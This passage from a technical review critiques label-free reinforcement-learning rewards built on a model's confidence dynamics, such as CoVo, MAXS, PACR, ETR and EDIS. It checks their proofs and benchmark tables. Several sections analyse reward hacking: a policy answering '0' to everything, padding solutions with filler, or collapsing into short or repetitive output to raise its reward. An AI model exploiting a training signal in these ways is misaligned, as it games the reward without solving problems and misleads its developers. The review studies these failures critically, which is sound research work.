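The linear reward falls from row to row as volatility rises. The vector reward dips slightly when the two solutions differ in volatility and recovers once both are equally volatile. Volatilities lie between 0 and 1, so no two arrows can be more than one radian apart. This limits the dip to about 12% below the average consistency.

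Zhang and colleagues claim that the vector reward rises with consistency and falls with volatility, just as the linear one does. The proof in their appendix doesn't establish the part about volatility. It derives the change in the reward when solution i becomes more volatile by an amount Δ, and the sign of that change depends on

−sin(Vᵢ − Vⱼ + Δ/2),

added up over the other solutions j, with more weight on those that have higher consistency. For a group of two, this is negative only if the midpoint between the old and new volatility of solution i lies above the volatility of solution j. The proof reaches this condition by assuming that an increase moves the solution away from its group and tends to be large. Going from the second row of the table to the third breaks that assumption. One solution's volatility rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the midpoint of 0.5 is below the other solution's 0.75,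 and the reward goes up.

CoVo could still lower volatility indirectly. A policy that settles early must have high consistency, because every check after it settles counts towards consistency. But high consistency doesn't mean that the policy settled early. The last solution in the earlier table has a consistency of 0.75 even though the policy abandons its answer at the final check.

The formula also doesn't rule out a policy that answers "0" to everything. If all 16 solutions end in 0, consistency is 1 by default because there is no rival answer. If one solution ends differently, the other 15 still have a consistency of 1 as long as the policy assigns 0 the higher probability at every check. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on questions that produce at least two answers, which removes only the first case. They also prove that CoVo improves accuracy within a certain time, but they assume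 that the reward already ranks the right answer highest.

### How CoVo compares with supervised training

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on mathematics questions with the answers removed. They compared CoVo with several methods that use the answers, including GRPO and Reinforce++, the algorithm they built CoVo on. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500. TTRL is a majority-voting method.

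| Method | Uses answers | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.0 | 63.6 | 76.4 |
| GRPO | Yes | 51.8 | 67.4 | 78.2 |
| Reinforce++ | Yes | 51.6 | 67.6 | 78.2 |
| TTRL | No | 51.0 | 67.8 | 78.2 |
| CoVo | No | 51.2 | 68.2 | 78.4 |

CoVo does about as well as supervised training, which is impressive for a method that trains without correct answers. The evidence that it sometimes does better is weaker. Its lead over Reinforce++ on the smaller Qwen model is 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500, and each score comes from a single deterministic run. On the AMC, which has 40 problems, its 2.5-point lead over the same method is one problem. Majority voting came equally close to the supervised methods, so it's hard to credit steadiness with much of the result.

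The tests of CoVo's parts don't support rewarding steadiness either. The full reward includes a curiosity bonus for steps whose wording is unlikely under the policy, meant to keep its solutions varied. Without this bonus, the smaller Qwen model scored 68.0% on MATH-500 with the vector reward and 66.4% with the linear reward. With the bonus, the scores were 68.2% and 67.8%. The linear reward penalises volatility in full, while the vector reward is close to a reward for consistency alone. If the benefit came from penalising volatility, we would expect the linear reward to do better. However, no run tested the obvious comparison, a reward for consistency alone.

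Training also made the policy more confident in its word choices, even with the curiosity bonus. The average entropy of the smaller Qwen model's reasoning on MATH problems fell from 0.150 before training to 0.082 with CoVo, 0.065 with majority voting and 0.033 with supervised GRPO. So a rise in confidence alone doesn't show whether a policy is exploiting its own probabilities or learning from real answers.

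### MAXS and steadiness at inference

*MAXS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses steadiness to choose steps while a language-model agent is solving a problem. The agent can call a search engine or run code as part of its reasoning. Its weights don't change, so it can't learn to exploit the measure, although the selection can still favour steps that are steady but wrong.

At each point, the agent proposes four possible next steps and then continues each of them for up to four more steps to see where it leads. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the log-probabilities that the model assigns to these future steps. MAXS calculates two variances for each candidate:

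- the *step variance*, which is the variance of the g values themselves,
- the *slope variance*, which is the variance of the differences g₂ − g₁, g₃ − g₂ and so on.

MAXS turns each variance V into a reward of exp(−V/0.6), so a perfectly steady continuation gets 1. A third score, the advantage, measures whether the continuation has become more probable than it was one step earlier. MAXS rescales all three scores across the candidates, then gives the advantage a weight of 0.5, the step variance 0.3 and the slope variance 0.2.

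The table shows how the two variances treat four made-up continuations.

| Log-probabilities of the future steps | Step variance | Slope variance |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −3, −4 | 1.25 | 0 |
| −4, −3, −2, −1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| −1, −2, −1, −2 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| −4, −4, −4, −4 | 0 | 0 |

The slope variance, like ordinary variance, ignores both the level of confidence and whether it is rising or falling. Step length may also distort it. If g is the total log-probability of a step, long steps have lower values than short ones. At an average of −0.2 per token, a 10-token step gets −2 and a 40-token step gets −8, so the variance would partly measure how much step length varies. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they correct for this.

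Their Proposition 3 states that a small slope variance prevents large changes in confidence. If the slope variance is at most ε and there are N steps, it says that any two log-probabilities satisfy

|gₘ − gₙ| ≤ √((N − 1)·ε)·|m − n|.

The first row of the table is a counterexample. All its differences are −1, so the slope variance is zero and we can set ε = 0. The proposition then requires all four log-probabilities to be equal, but they fall from −1 to −4, which means the probability falls from about 37% to less than 2%.

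The proof in the appendix is correct until its last step. It splits the change between two steps into a steady trend and irregular departures from that trend, and arrives at the bound

|gₘ − gₙ| ≤ |m − n|·|average slope| + √(|m − n|·(N − 1)·ε).

For the counterexample, the first term is 3 × 1 and the second is 0, which gives the correct limit of 3. The proof then drops the first term for "worst-case or centered-slope settings", in which the average slope is close to zero. But a zero average slope is the mildest case, since any trend adds to the change. A low slope variance guarantees only that confidence moves at a nearly constant rate, and that rate can be steeply downward.

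The measures may still be useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested two models that can read images and text, removing one part of MAXS at a time and averaging accuracy over five benchmarks of math and science problems.

| Version | MiMo-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAXS | 63.46 | 42.85 |
| Without slope variance | 62.41 | 38.79 |
| Without step variance | 61.35 | 37.67 |
| Without advantage | 60.96 | 36.94 |
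| Without looking ahead | 58.50 | 33.41 |

Removing the step variance lowered accuracy by 2.1 points with one model and 5.2 with the other, and removing the slope variance lowered it by 1.1 and 4.1. This is more direct evidence for a steadiness term than CoVo offers, because each comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only the selection rule. A separate test of the weights is harder to interpret. With the advantage alone and neither variance, accuracy was 55.2%, below both the 63.5% of the full method and the 58.5% that the first model reached with no lookahead. The advantage score therefore seems to lower accuracy unless something else balances it.

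The paper describes its selection rule in two ways, and the influence of the variances depends on which one is used. The algorithm draws a candidate at random, favoring those with better scores. Under that rule, if one perfectly steady candidate faced three extremely unsteady ones, the step variance would raise its chance of selection from 25% to only about 30%. The case studies instead describe choosing the candidate with the highest score, so even a small difference in score can determine the choice.

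In one of those case studies, MAXS fails on a question about the age difference between two people in a picture. One candidate step used the search engine to identify them, but the results were ambiguous and the step scored −0.205. Another relied on the model's own recognition, which was wrong but produced a coherent explanation, and it scored −0.123. MAXS chose the second step. The agent then looked up the birth dates of the wrong people, subtracted correctly and answered 15 years instead of 7. Only the combined scores are available, so we can't tell whether the variances or the advantage made the second step score higher.

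### Rewarding the direction of confidence

We might expect a good solution to make the policy more confident as it goes along, but penalizing variance discourages this increase. Three methods base the reward on the direction in which confidence moves.

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, track the policy's confidence in the known right answer. After each step, they append a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and calculate the log-probability of the right answer. The gain from a step is the change in this number. PACR stands for progressively ascending confidence reward and comes in two versions:

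- The sparse version gives each solution a bonus equal to the share of its steps with a positive gain.
- The dense version rewards each step for the gains from that step onward, with later gains counting for less.

Of the two versions, the sparse one is closer to a smoothness reward. Suppose the log-probability of the right answer goes from −4 to −3, then to −3.2, then to −1. Two of the three gains are positive, so the bonus is 0.67. If it instead rises from −4 to −3.9, −3.8 and −3.7, the bonus is 1, even though the policy's final probability for the right answer is less than 3%, compared with 37% in the first case. A series of tiny improvements therefore gets a larger bonus than a large improvement preceded by a small setback.

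The dense version takes the size of the gains into account, but it somewhat encourages long solutions. At each step number, PACR rescales the solutions in the group so that the lowest gets 0 and the highest gets 1, counting any solution that has already ended as zero. Once all the other solutions have ended, every further step of the longest one gets the full bonus as long as its remaining gains total more than zero.

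Yoon and colleagues support the idea with a short proof. If the policy is given the right answer and writes a step that fits it, that step cannot, on average, lower the answer's log-probability. This is because the average gain equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. But a policy in training writes its steps without being given the answer, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

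PACR adds its bonus to the outcome reward for both right and wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.7% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with a variant of GRPO that used only the outcome reward, and 44.2% with the dense version of PACR. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 49.6% to 52.6%. Most of both gains came from the 2024 AIME, where the larger model solved four more of the 30 problems, a gain of 13.3 points. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose only from 81.8% to 81.9%. The sparse version gained less, averaging 42.6% with the smaller model and 51.0% with the larger.

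Yoon and colleagues also tested penalising weak steps as well as rewarding good ones. They subtracted the average of the other solutions in the group, so a step with below-average gains got a negative advantage. The policy learned faster at first but then levelled off, and the version with only positive bonuses reached a higher final accuracy. They suggest that the penalties cut exploration short. This is a reason to be cautious about any reward that penalises drops in confidence, although their penalty also applied to small gains.

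The other two methods use entropy, so they measure how sure the policy is of the next word, whatever the right answer may be. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, want to shorten reasoning, and they found that solutions tended to be shorter when entropy fell along the way. Their entropy trend reward measures entropy at the end of each step. Simply adding up the drops would depend only on the first and last values, so they carry part of each drop forward. If Δ is the drop in entropy at the current step, the running trend S becomes

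S = 0.9·(previous S) + Δ,

and the reward is the sum of S over all the steps. An early drop counts many times over, because it stays in the trend for the rest of the solution.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, look at every token instead of every step. They add up all the drops in entropy larger than 0.01 and ignore the rises. Then they divide the sum by the logarithm of the reasoning's length, so that a solution doesn't get a much larger bonus just for being longer. In a second phase of training, they replace the entropy bonus with a reward for solutions that are shorter than others to the same question.

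The table compares the two rewards on the same made-up entropies. For ERR+ it gives the sum of the drops, leaving out the 0.01 threshold and the division, which would be the same for every row.

| Entropies | Variance | ETR reward | ERR+ sum of drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.19 | 2.71 | 1 |
| 2, 1.67, 1.33, 1 | 0.14 | 1.87 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 | 1.81 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1 |
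| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ETR and ERR+ both rank the last row lowest, although a reward for low variance would rank it highest. ETR mainly rewards becoming sure early. It gives the zigzag in the third row almost as much as the gradual descent and far more than the late breakthrough. ERR+ gives the zigzag twice as much as any other row, because every rise creates room for another drop. In effect, it rewards fluctuation, which is close to the opposite of rewarding smoothness.

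ETR's formula can also reward unnecessary length. Xiong and colleagues write that extra steps are rewarded only if they continue to reduce uncertainty. But a step that leaves entropy unchanged still adds nine tenths of the previous trend to the reward, so after an early drop the policy can increase its reward by continuing to write. In their experiments, though, the average solution from a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters fell from 8,500 tokens to 2,800, and average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 68.0%. The main comparison doesn't include a run with the correctness reward alone, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for some of the gain in accuracy. PEAR, an existing method that penalises average entropy, reached 69.8% with solutions of about 5,100 tokens.

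### Why these bonuses depend on the right answer

Jiang and colleagues give the entropy bonus only when the final answer is right. Otherwise, they argue, a policy could get the bonus for reasoning that looks well structured but is wrong. They don't treat a drop in entropy as evidence that a particular step is correct, since entropy falls just as readily when the policy commits to a mistake. The bonus is meant to distinguish between right solutions, which would otherwise all get the same reward.

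With these settings, a right answer earns between 1 and 1.5 and a wrong one earns 0.1, so reducing entropy can't raise a wrong solution's reward above a right one's. Within a group of right solutions, however, only the bonus differs, and GRPO scales up even small differences. Limiting the bonus to right answers therefore doesn't stop a policy from creating extra swings in entropy on problems it can already solve. The cap of 1.5 may limit this by accident. A solution with 1,000 tokens of reasoning reaches the cap when its drops in entropy add up to about 11.5, or little more than 0.01 per token. If most right solutions reach the cap, they will all receive the same reward.

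ETR has the same condition. Xiong and colleagues also trained the DeepSeek model without it, rewarding only the entropy trend and not correctness. Solutions on MATH-500 shrank from 4,200 tokens to about 700, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.6%. Accuracy also fell from 80.0% to 65.0% on the AMC and from 43.3% to 23.3% on the AIME. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 24.2% to 29.8%, even though those solutions also shrank to about 700 tokens.

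This is one of the clearer results on rewarding a policy for how its own confidence changes as it reasons. The policy learned to lower its entropy by stopping its reasoning early, and it got worse at the mathematics problems. But ETR rewards a downward trend in entropy, not low variance, so the experiment doesn't show what rewarding smoothness alone would do.

### Gains and collapse without labels

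*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, from March 2026, studies the wider family of rewards to which CoVo belongs. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training on an outcome reward, and the unsupervised kind replaces the known answers with some signal that needs no labels. The study trained policies with five such rewards:

- majority voting,
- self-certainty,
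- the probability of the whole response,
- entropy at the level of single tokens,
- entropy at the level of the whole response.

Accuracy improved early in training and later collapsed. The collapse took different forms, including very short solutions and repetitive output from the policy.

The formulas suggest why these rewards favour short or repetitive responses. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so rewarding it favours short responses, just as rewarding a product of step scores does. Averaging entropy over tokens removes that pressure but encourages repetition. Once a policy has written the same sentence several times, the next word is almost certain, so each repetition lowers the average entropy. Penalising fluctuation would be unlikely to help, since the entropy of a repeated sentence is low and steady.

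CoVo appears in the study's taxonomy of rewards but wasn't one of the five that it trained, so the results don't show that CoVo collapses. In Zhang and colleagues' own training curves, CoVo's reward continued to identify right answers more reliably than majority voting did, but they trained for only one pass through the data. CoVo measures confidence in the final answer, so repetition doesn't raise its reward in the same way as it lowers average entropy. Repetition could still raise the reward for a policy that has already settled on an answer. If the solution with the nearest answers 30, 30, 24, 24 continued with four more steps of filler and the policy still favoured 24, its consistency would rise from 0.50 to 0.75 and its volatility would fall from 0.25 to about 0.13.

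## Whether steady confidence goes with correct answers

Smoothness rewards assume that a policy's correct solutions are usually steadier than its incorrect ones. PROGRS's gain from its fluctuation penalty does not show whether this is true. A direct test would compare correct and incorrect solutions from a policy that was not rewarded for steadiness. CoVo makes this comparison in its distance curves, but only for how early the policy settles on an answer.

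### Entropy spikes in wrong solutions

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that steady confidence goes with correct answers in *EDIS*. They measured the policy's entropy at each token of its solutions to mathematics problems and counted a spike wherever entropy changed by more than 0.7 from one token to the next.

| Policy | Spikes per right solution | Spikes per wrong solution | Ratio |
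|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49.3 | 82.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.9 | 133.8 | 3.6 |

The difference is about one standard deviation for both policies. That is large, but plenty of wrong solutions still have few spikes.

The method's main score, the Entropy Dynamics Instability Score (EDIS), averages two other counts, bursts and rebounds, and multiplies the result by one plus the variance of the entropy. A *burst* is a rise in entropy of more than 1.36 over a short window. A *rebound* is a token whose entropy is more than 1.33 above the lowest value so far.

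The rebound count depends less on the order of tokens than its name suggests. Once the policy has written one token with near-zero entropy, the lowest entropy so far stays near zero. From then on, every token with entropy above about 1.33 counts as a rebound, whatever came just before it. A solution with fifty such tokens gets a count of about fifty, however evenly they are spread.

EDIS seems to pick up something that average entropy misses. Zhu and colleagues took 26,356 solutions from the smaller policy and compared random pairs of one right and one wrong solution. EDIS rated the right one steadier in 80.4% of pairs, while mean entropy favoured it in 67.3%. The solutions came from four benchmarks of varying difficulty, so some of this success may come from telling easy problems from hard ones. Choosing among solutions to the same problem avoids that. When Zhu and colleagues kept the 8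 solutions with the lowest EDIS out of 128, average accuracy rose from 29.9% to 54.5%. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it rose from 58.8% to 62.2%.

They also let the solutions vote on the answer, weighting each vote by 1/(score + 0.1). With the largest pool of candidates, accuracy was 60.6% when the score was EDIS and 50.9% when it was mean entropy. This comparison favours EDIS somewhat, because its scores cover a much wider range. For example, one right solution in the paper has a mean entropy of 0.16 and an EDIS of 7.9, while one wrong solution has 0.57 and 110.8. The right solution's vote counts 2.6 times as much as the wrong one's with entropy weights, and 14 times as much with EDIS weights. Some of the ten-point gap could therefore come from more unequal weights instead of a better ranking.

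### Two definitions of an even solution

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, start from a hypothesis about human language, that speakers spread information evenly so as not to overload the listener. To see whether good reasoning does the same, they split each solution at blank lines, averaged the token entropy within each step, and rescaled the results so that the solution's lowest step was 0 and its highest was 1. They then measured evenness in two ways:

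- *Global* unevenness is the variance of the rescaled values over the whole solution.
- *Local* unevenness is the number of changes between neighbouring steps that lie more than three standard deviations from that solution's average change.

For each problem, they sampled five solutions and picked the most or least even. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Policy and benchmark | Average of all | Locally even | Locally uneven | Globally even | Globally uneven |
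|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 40 | 53 | 27 | 33 | 52 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, BRUMO 2025 | 54 | 56 | 39 | 44 | 64 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, HMMT 2025 | 24 | 30 | 18 | 16 | 26 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MinervaMath | 30 | 31 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67 | 69 | 63 | 66 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B, BRUMO 2025 | 68 | 70 | 63 | 68 | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 43 | 48 | 40 | 41 | 47 |
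| Qwen3-8B, MinervaMath | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 33 |

Locally even solutions did better in seven of the eight rows and tied in the other. When unevenness was measured by variance, the most uneven solutions did better in six rows. In a companion analysis, also from October 2025, the same researchers used a measure that combined entropy with log-probabilities. On AIME 2025, the most uneven solutions were right 72.2% of the time and the most even 64.4%, a gap of about two problems out of 30.

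The current version of *Revisiting* recommends only local evenness and reports that correct solutions tend to be globally uneven. Its abstract recommends more uniform solutions without that limit, which can make the two papers look contradictory. Someone who read only the abstract and penalised variance would probably penalise the better solutions.

On AIME 2025, the average entropy of correct solutions fluctuated early on and then fell towards zero, while that of wrong solutions stayed noisy. This could explain the high variance, because a policy that explores and then commits has a wide spread of entropies, as in the previous section's examples of falling entropy.

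The local measure is harder to interpret because it compares each change with the solution's own usual changes. Here are four made-up solutions of 20 steps each.

| Rescaled entropy over 20 steps | Variance | Large local changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall from 1 to 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Ten steps at 1, then ten at 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Alternating between 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All at 0 except one in the middle at 1 | 0.05 | 2 |

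The alternating solution jumps as much as possible, yet it counts as perfectly even locally because every jump is normal for that solution. It fits the profile that did well in the experiment, with high variance and no local changes that count as large. The last solution is almost flat, yet it fits the profile that did badly. Rescaling also hides the size of the swings, so a solution whose entropy alternates between 0.30 and 0.32 gets the same two scores as one that alternates between 0.1 and 0.9.

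The local measure also can't register anything in a solution with fewer than 12 steps. Among n changes, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the average, so exceeding three standard deviations takes at least 11 changes, or 12 steps. This probably explains why the locally even and locally uneven choices had identical accuracy in all nine comparisons when Gwak and colleagues cut the solutions into steps of 2,048 tokens as a robustness check. Few solutions would have had 12 steps that long, so nearly all would have tied at zero.

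In another check, Gwak and colleagues started a new step at words such as "But" and "Wait". This reversed the result for variance for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025. The most even solutions were right 43% of the time and the most uneven 27%. They describe such departures as minor, but this one is about five problems out of 30. The sign of the correlation can apparently depend on where a step begins.

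### Whether the sign depends on training

In *The Density of Thought*, Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) propose that whether steadier confidence goes with right or wrong answers depends on how a model was trained. They gave six models 60 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Four of the models had ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The other two were distilled from (trained on the outputs of) a model trained by reinforcement learning. For each solution, Kalhan and colleagues averaged the negative log-probability of the tokens in each step, rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 and took their variance. The gap is the mean variance of right solutions minus that of wrong ones, so a positive gap should mean that confidence is more uneven in right solutions.

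| Model | Training | Gap | Paper's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Supervised | −0.029 | Reversed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Supervised | +0.020 | Right solutions more even |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Supervised | −0.003 | No clear difference |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | −0.001 | No clear difference |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distilled | +0.013 | Right solutions more uneven |
| R1-Distill-7B | Distilled | +0.014 | Right solutions more uneven |

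The paper interprets +0.020 and +0.013 in opposite ways. If the stated definition is correct, the supervised 1.5B model has the same sign as both distilled models, and the claimed reversal disappears. If the signs in the supervised rows are wrong, the 1.5B models do differ, but the supervised 0.5B model then has the same sign as the distilled ones. Either way, the two smallest supervised models have opposite signs, so the type of training can't fully explain the results.

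The gaps also look unstable. Another table in the paper gives the supervised 1.5B model's gap as +0.002, with the same 60 problems and 51.7% accuracy. The model got 31 solutions right and 29 wrong, which isn't many for estimating a small difference in variance.

Each model wrote only one solution per problem, so the right and wrong solutions also come from different problems, the right ones presumably from easier problems. If easier problems take fewer steps, the rescaling will make right solutions look more uneven even if the policy's confidence behaves the same way on every problem. After rescaling, a two-step solution always has values of 0 and 1, and therefore a variance of 0.25. With three steps, the variance is between 0.17 and 0.22, and a steady fall over ten steps gives 0.10.

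### Length as a confounder

Length could distort the other studies too. EDIS and the simpler spike count are totals, so a longer solution has more chances to add to them. If the smaller policy's wrong solutions were 1.7 times as long as its right ones, both would have the same number of spikes per token. Explaining the ratio of 3.6 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct would require a much bigger difference in length. That is possible, because the standard deviation of its spike count in wrong solutions is 146, larger than the mean, which suggests that a few of them have a very large number of spikes.

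Solution length could also explain both of Gwak and colleagues' main findings. A solution with more steps has more chances for a large local change. It also tends to have a more extreme highest or lowest step entropy, so rescaling squeezes the other values closer together. If step entropies were random draws from a bell curve, the rescaled variance would be about 0.1 for ten steps and 0.04 for a hundred. Short solutions would therefore look locally even and globally uneven, which is the combination that did well. This explanation requires correct solutions to be shorter, which may not always be true, since Gwak and colleagues' case studies include some concise wrong solutions.

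An audit of robot training data shows how much a length effect can matter. Developers often train robot arms to imitate human demonstrations, and some use smoothness to decide which demonstrations to keep. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tests several smoothness measures on 200 recordings of people guiding an arm to move a can, half by better operators and half by worse ones. One, spectral arc length, scores how jagged the frequency spectrum of the arm's speed is. Another, jerk, is the average rate at which the arm's acceleration changes. The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a random demonstration by a better operator above a random one by a worse operator, where 0.5 is guessing.

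| Measure | All 200 | 40 of similar duration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration alone | 0.957 | 0.485 |
| Spectral arc length | 0.952 | 0.628 |
| Jerk | 0.584 | 0.896 |

Spectral arc length scored very well mostly because it tracked duration. Its correlation with duration was 0.97, and the worse operators took about twice as long. Dividing it by duration lowered its score on all 200 recordings to 0.582. The figures for the group of similar duration are rough because it contained only seven demonstrations by worse operators, but a second task gave the same pattern. Controlling for duration in that task lowered the score for spectral arc length from 0.898 to 0.480 and raised the score for jerk from 0.431 to 0.896.

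Bassi also tested how well smoothness measures separated successes from failures in 3,900 machine-generated attempts that all lasted 150 steps. Jerk scored 0.706 and spectral arc length 0.454. A third measure, the distance between the arm's path and a smoothed copy of it, scored 0.376, so failures tended to score as smoother on it. In one failed attempt, the arm hovered while its gripper opened and closed, and a smooth curve could follow that path closely. Succeeding required a large movement down to the can, which the curve couldn't follow.

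Choosing training data with this third measure lowered the success rate. A policy that imitated the half of the attempts with the smoothest paths succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 36.0% for a policy that imitated a random half. With a different type of policy, the measure again came last, but the difference was within the noise.

These numbers from robot movements don't carry over to reasoning in language models, but the controls do. Zhu and colleagues could report spikes per token, or compare right and wrong solutions of similar length to the same problem. If EDIS works partly by favouring short solutions, that hardly matters for choosing among finished ones, but it matters a great deal for a reward, because a policy could raise its reward simply by writing less.

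### Confidence dynamics as a diagnostic

Another way to use changes in confidence is to learn from data which ones predict failure. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this for agents that solve problems in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine. They want to estimate the chance that a finished run succeeded. From the log-probabilities of everything the agent wrote, they calculate 48 features of four kinds:

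- how confidence changes from step to step,
- how much it varies within a step,
- how confident the agent was in its first and last steps,
- how many steps there were and how long they were.

A logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It learns the weights from runs with known outcomes, so the designer doesn't need to decide in advance whether fluctuation is good or bad. Including length as a feature also helps separate the effect of length from that of fluctuation, at least partly.

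On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the version that keeps only the most useful features ranked a successful run above a failed one 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the agent's average confidence in its last step. On GPQA, the figure was 70.6%, compared with 64.9% for average confidence over the whole run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, it was only 64.4%, barely above the 62.8% of the best simpler method. Changes in confidence therefore carry some information about whether a run succeeded, but much less than the only reward in a training run should.

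The useful features also varied from task to task. On SimpleQA, the regression relied on changes between steps, stability within steps, and the first and last steps. On GPQA, it relied mostly on the first and last steps. Weights learned on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, but poorly on GPQA, where the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for weights learned on GPQA itself. By contrast, a smoothness reward with a fixed formula penalises fluctuation equally on every task.

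### Why the correlation may not survive training

Suppose a policy solves 60% of problems, and 80% of its right solutions are steady but only 40% of its wrong ones are. Then 48% of all its solutions are steady and right, and 16% are steady and wrong. A steady solution is therefore right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for all its solutions.

Now suppose that training rewards steadiness, and the policy learns to write 90% of its wrong solutions steadily without solving any more problems. Steady wrong solutions now make up 36% of all solutions, and only 57% of steady solutions are right, compared with 60% of solutions overall. Steadiness used to be a good sign because wrong solutions fluctuated more often, but now it is a slightly bad one.

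As with MAXS, selecting solutions by EDIS does not change the policy, so the resulting gains are weak evidence of what happens when a policy trains on the score.

Zhu and colleagues ran a small training experiment that comes closer. They kept the outcome reward but gave more weight to correct solutions with low EDIS and wrong solutions with high EDIS. Both changes favour steadiness, so confident mistakes get the lightest penalty, which is the opposite of what CVPO's developers intended.

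EDIS fell below 5, compared with about 15 after ordinary training, and solutions shrank from 620–646 tokens to 453–525. Adding the weights during training also raised majority-vote accuracy on the AMC from 62.1% to 66.8%, with EDIS selection at test time in both cases. The gain is about two problems out of 40, and each figure is the best result from checks made every ten steps, so chance could explain much of it. The outcome reward may also have kept the policy from becoming steadily confident in wrong answers.

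Throughout 500 training steps, wrong solutions had 1.9 to 2.7 times as many spikes as right ones. The paper doesn't specify whether that run used the EDIS weights. If it was ordinary training, the result shows that the correlation can survive reinforcement learning that doesn't target steadiness. A harder test would be to measure this ratio in a policy rewarded for having few spikes.

Two experiments changed how steady the reasoning was without any training. In one, Kalhan and colleagues inserted a corrective phrase whenever the variance drifted from its target, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 8.3%. Interrupting a model in the middle of a step could cause that drop by itself, so the result isn't much evidence against steadiness.

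Gwak and colleagues ran a gentler experiment, in which they asked the policy to explain its reasoning to a listener. Large local changes became 29% less common for Qwen3-8B and 18% less common for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and global variance rose by 6% and 11%, respectively. Both changes brought the reasoning closer to the pattern seen in correct solutions, yet accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 67% to 63% for Qwen3-8B and from 41% to 37% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These drops are small for a set of 30 problems, but accuracy showed no sign of the improvement that the correlation would predict. Gwak and colleagues warn that treating their scores as constraints on style could encourage superficial changes to the reasoning without improving it.

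## How a calibrated judge's confidence should move

A smoothness reward discourages changes in the judge's confidence. But a judge that forecasts success accurately has to change its forecast as it reads, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much, on average.

Suppose a judge gives a partial solution a score of 0.6, and 60% of the policy's continuations reach the right answer. If half of the possible next steps lead to a score of 0.9, the other half must average 0.3, because the overall success rate is 60%. In general, the average of the possible next scores, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the current score. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. If the next score would be 0.7 on average, the current score should already be 0.7.

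A rise can still be more likely than a fall. A judge at 0.9 might go to 0.95 nine times out of ten and to 0.45 the other time, which averages 0.9. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* that the size of the next change can also be predictable, since little is left to learn once most of the evidence is in.

The martingale property requires a fairly strong kind of calibration. Suppose half of all solutions succeed, and a judge correctly scores each one 1 or 0 after the first step, then scores them all 0.5 after the second. Its scores match the success rates at both steps, yet every score of 1 predictably falls to 0.5. The judge must also retain the information it had earlier and forecast outcomes for the policy that is actually writing the next step.

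### The movement identity

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the martingale property to calculate how much a forecast should move in total. They measure movement by the squared change in the forecast p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. If the next score is q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

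The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is already settled before the next step, and p − q averages zero because the scores are a martingale. The left side therefore averages zero too. Adding up all the steps from the first score p₀ to the last score p_T gives

expected sum of squared changes = p₀(1 − p₀) − expected p_T(1 − p_T).

For a calibrated judge that starts at 0.5 and ends certain, the squared changes in confidence add up to 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 on average, however many steps the solution has. For example, the judge might go from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75, and then to 0 or 1. Three quarters of the time it continues in the same direction, and the squared changes add up to 0.125. The rest of the time it reverses, and they add up to 0.625. The weighted average is 0.25.

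Right and wrong solutions can have very different shares of this movement. The table compares three made-up kinds of problem, each with three steps and a starting score of 0.5.

| What the judge learns from | Movement if right | Movement if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slips, any of which ruins the solution | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| An insight that could come at any step | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

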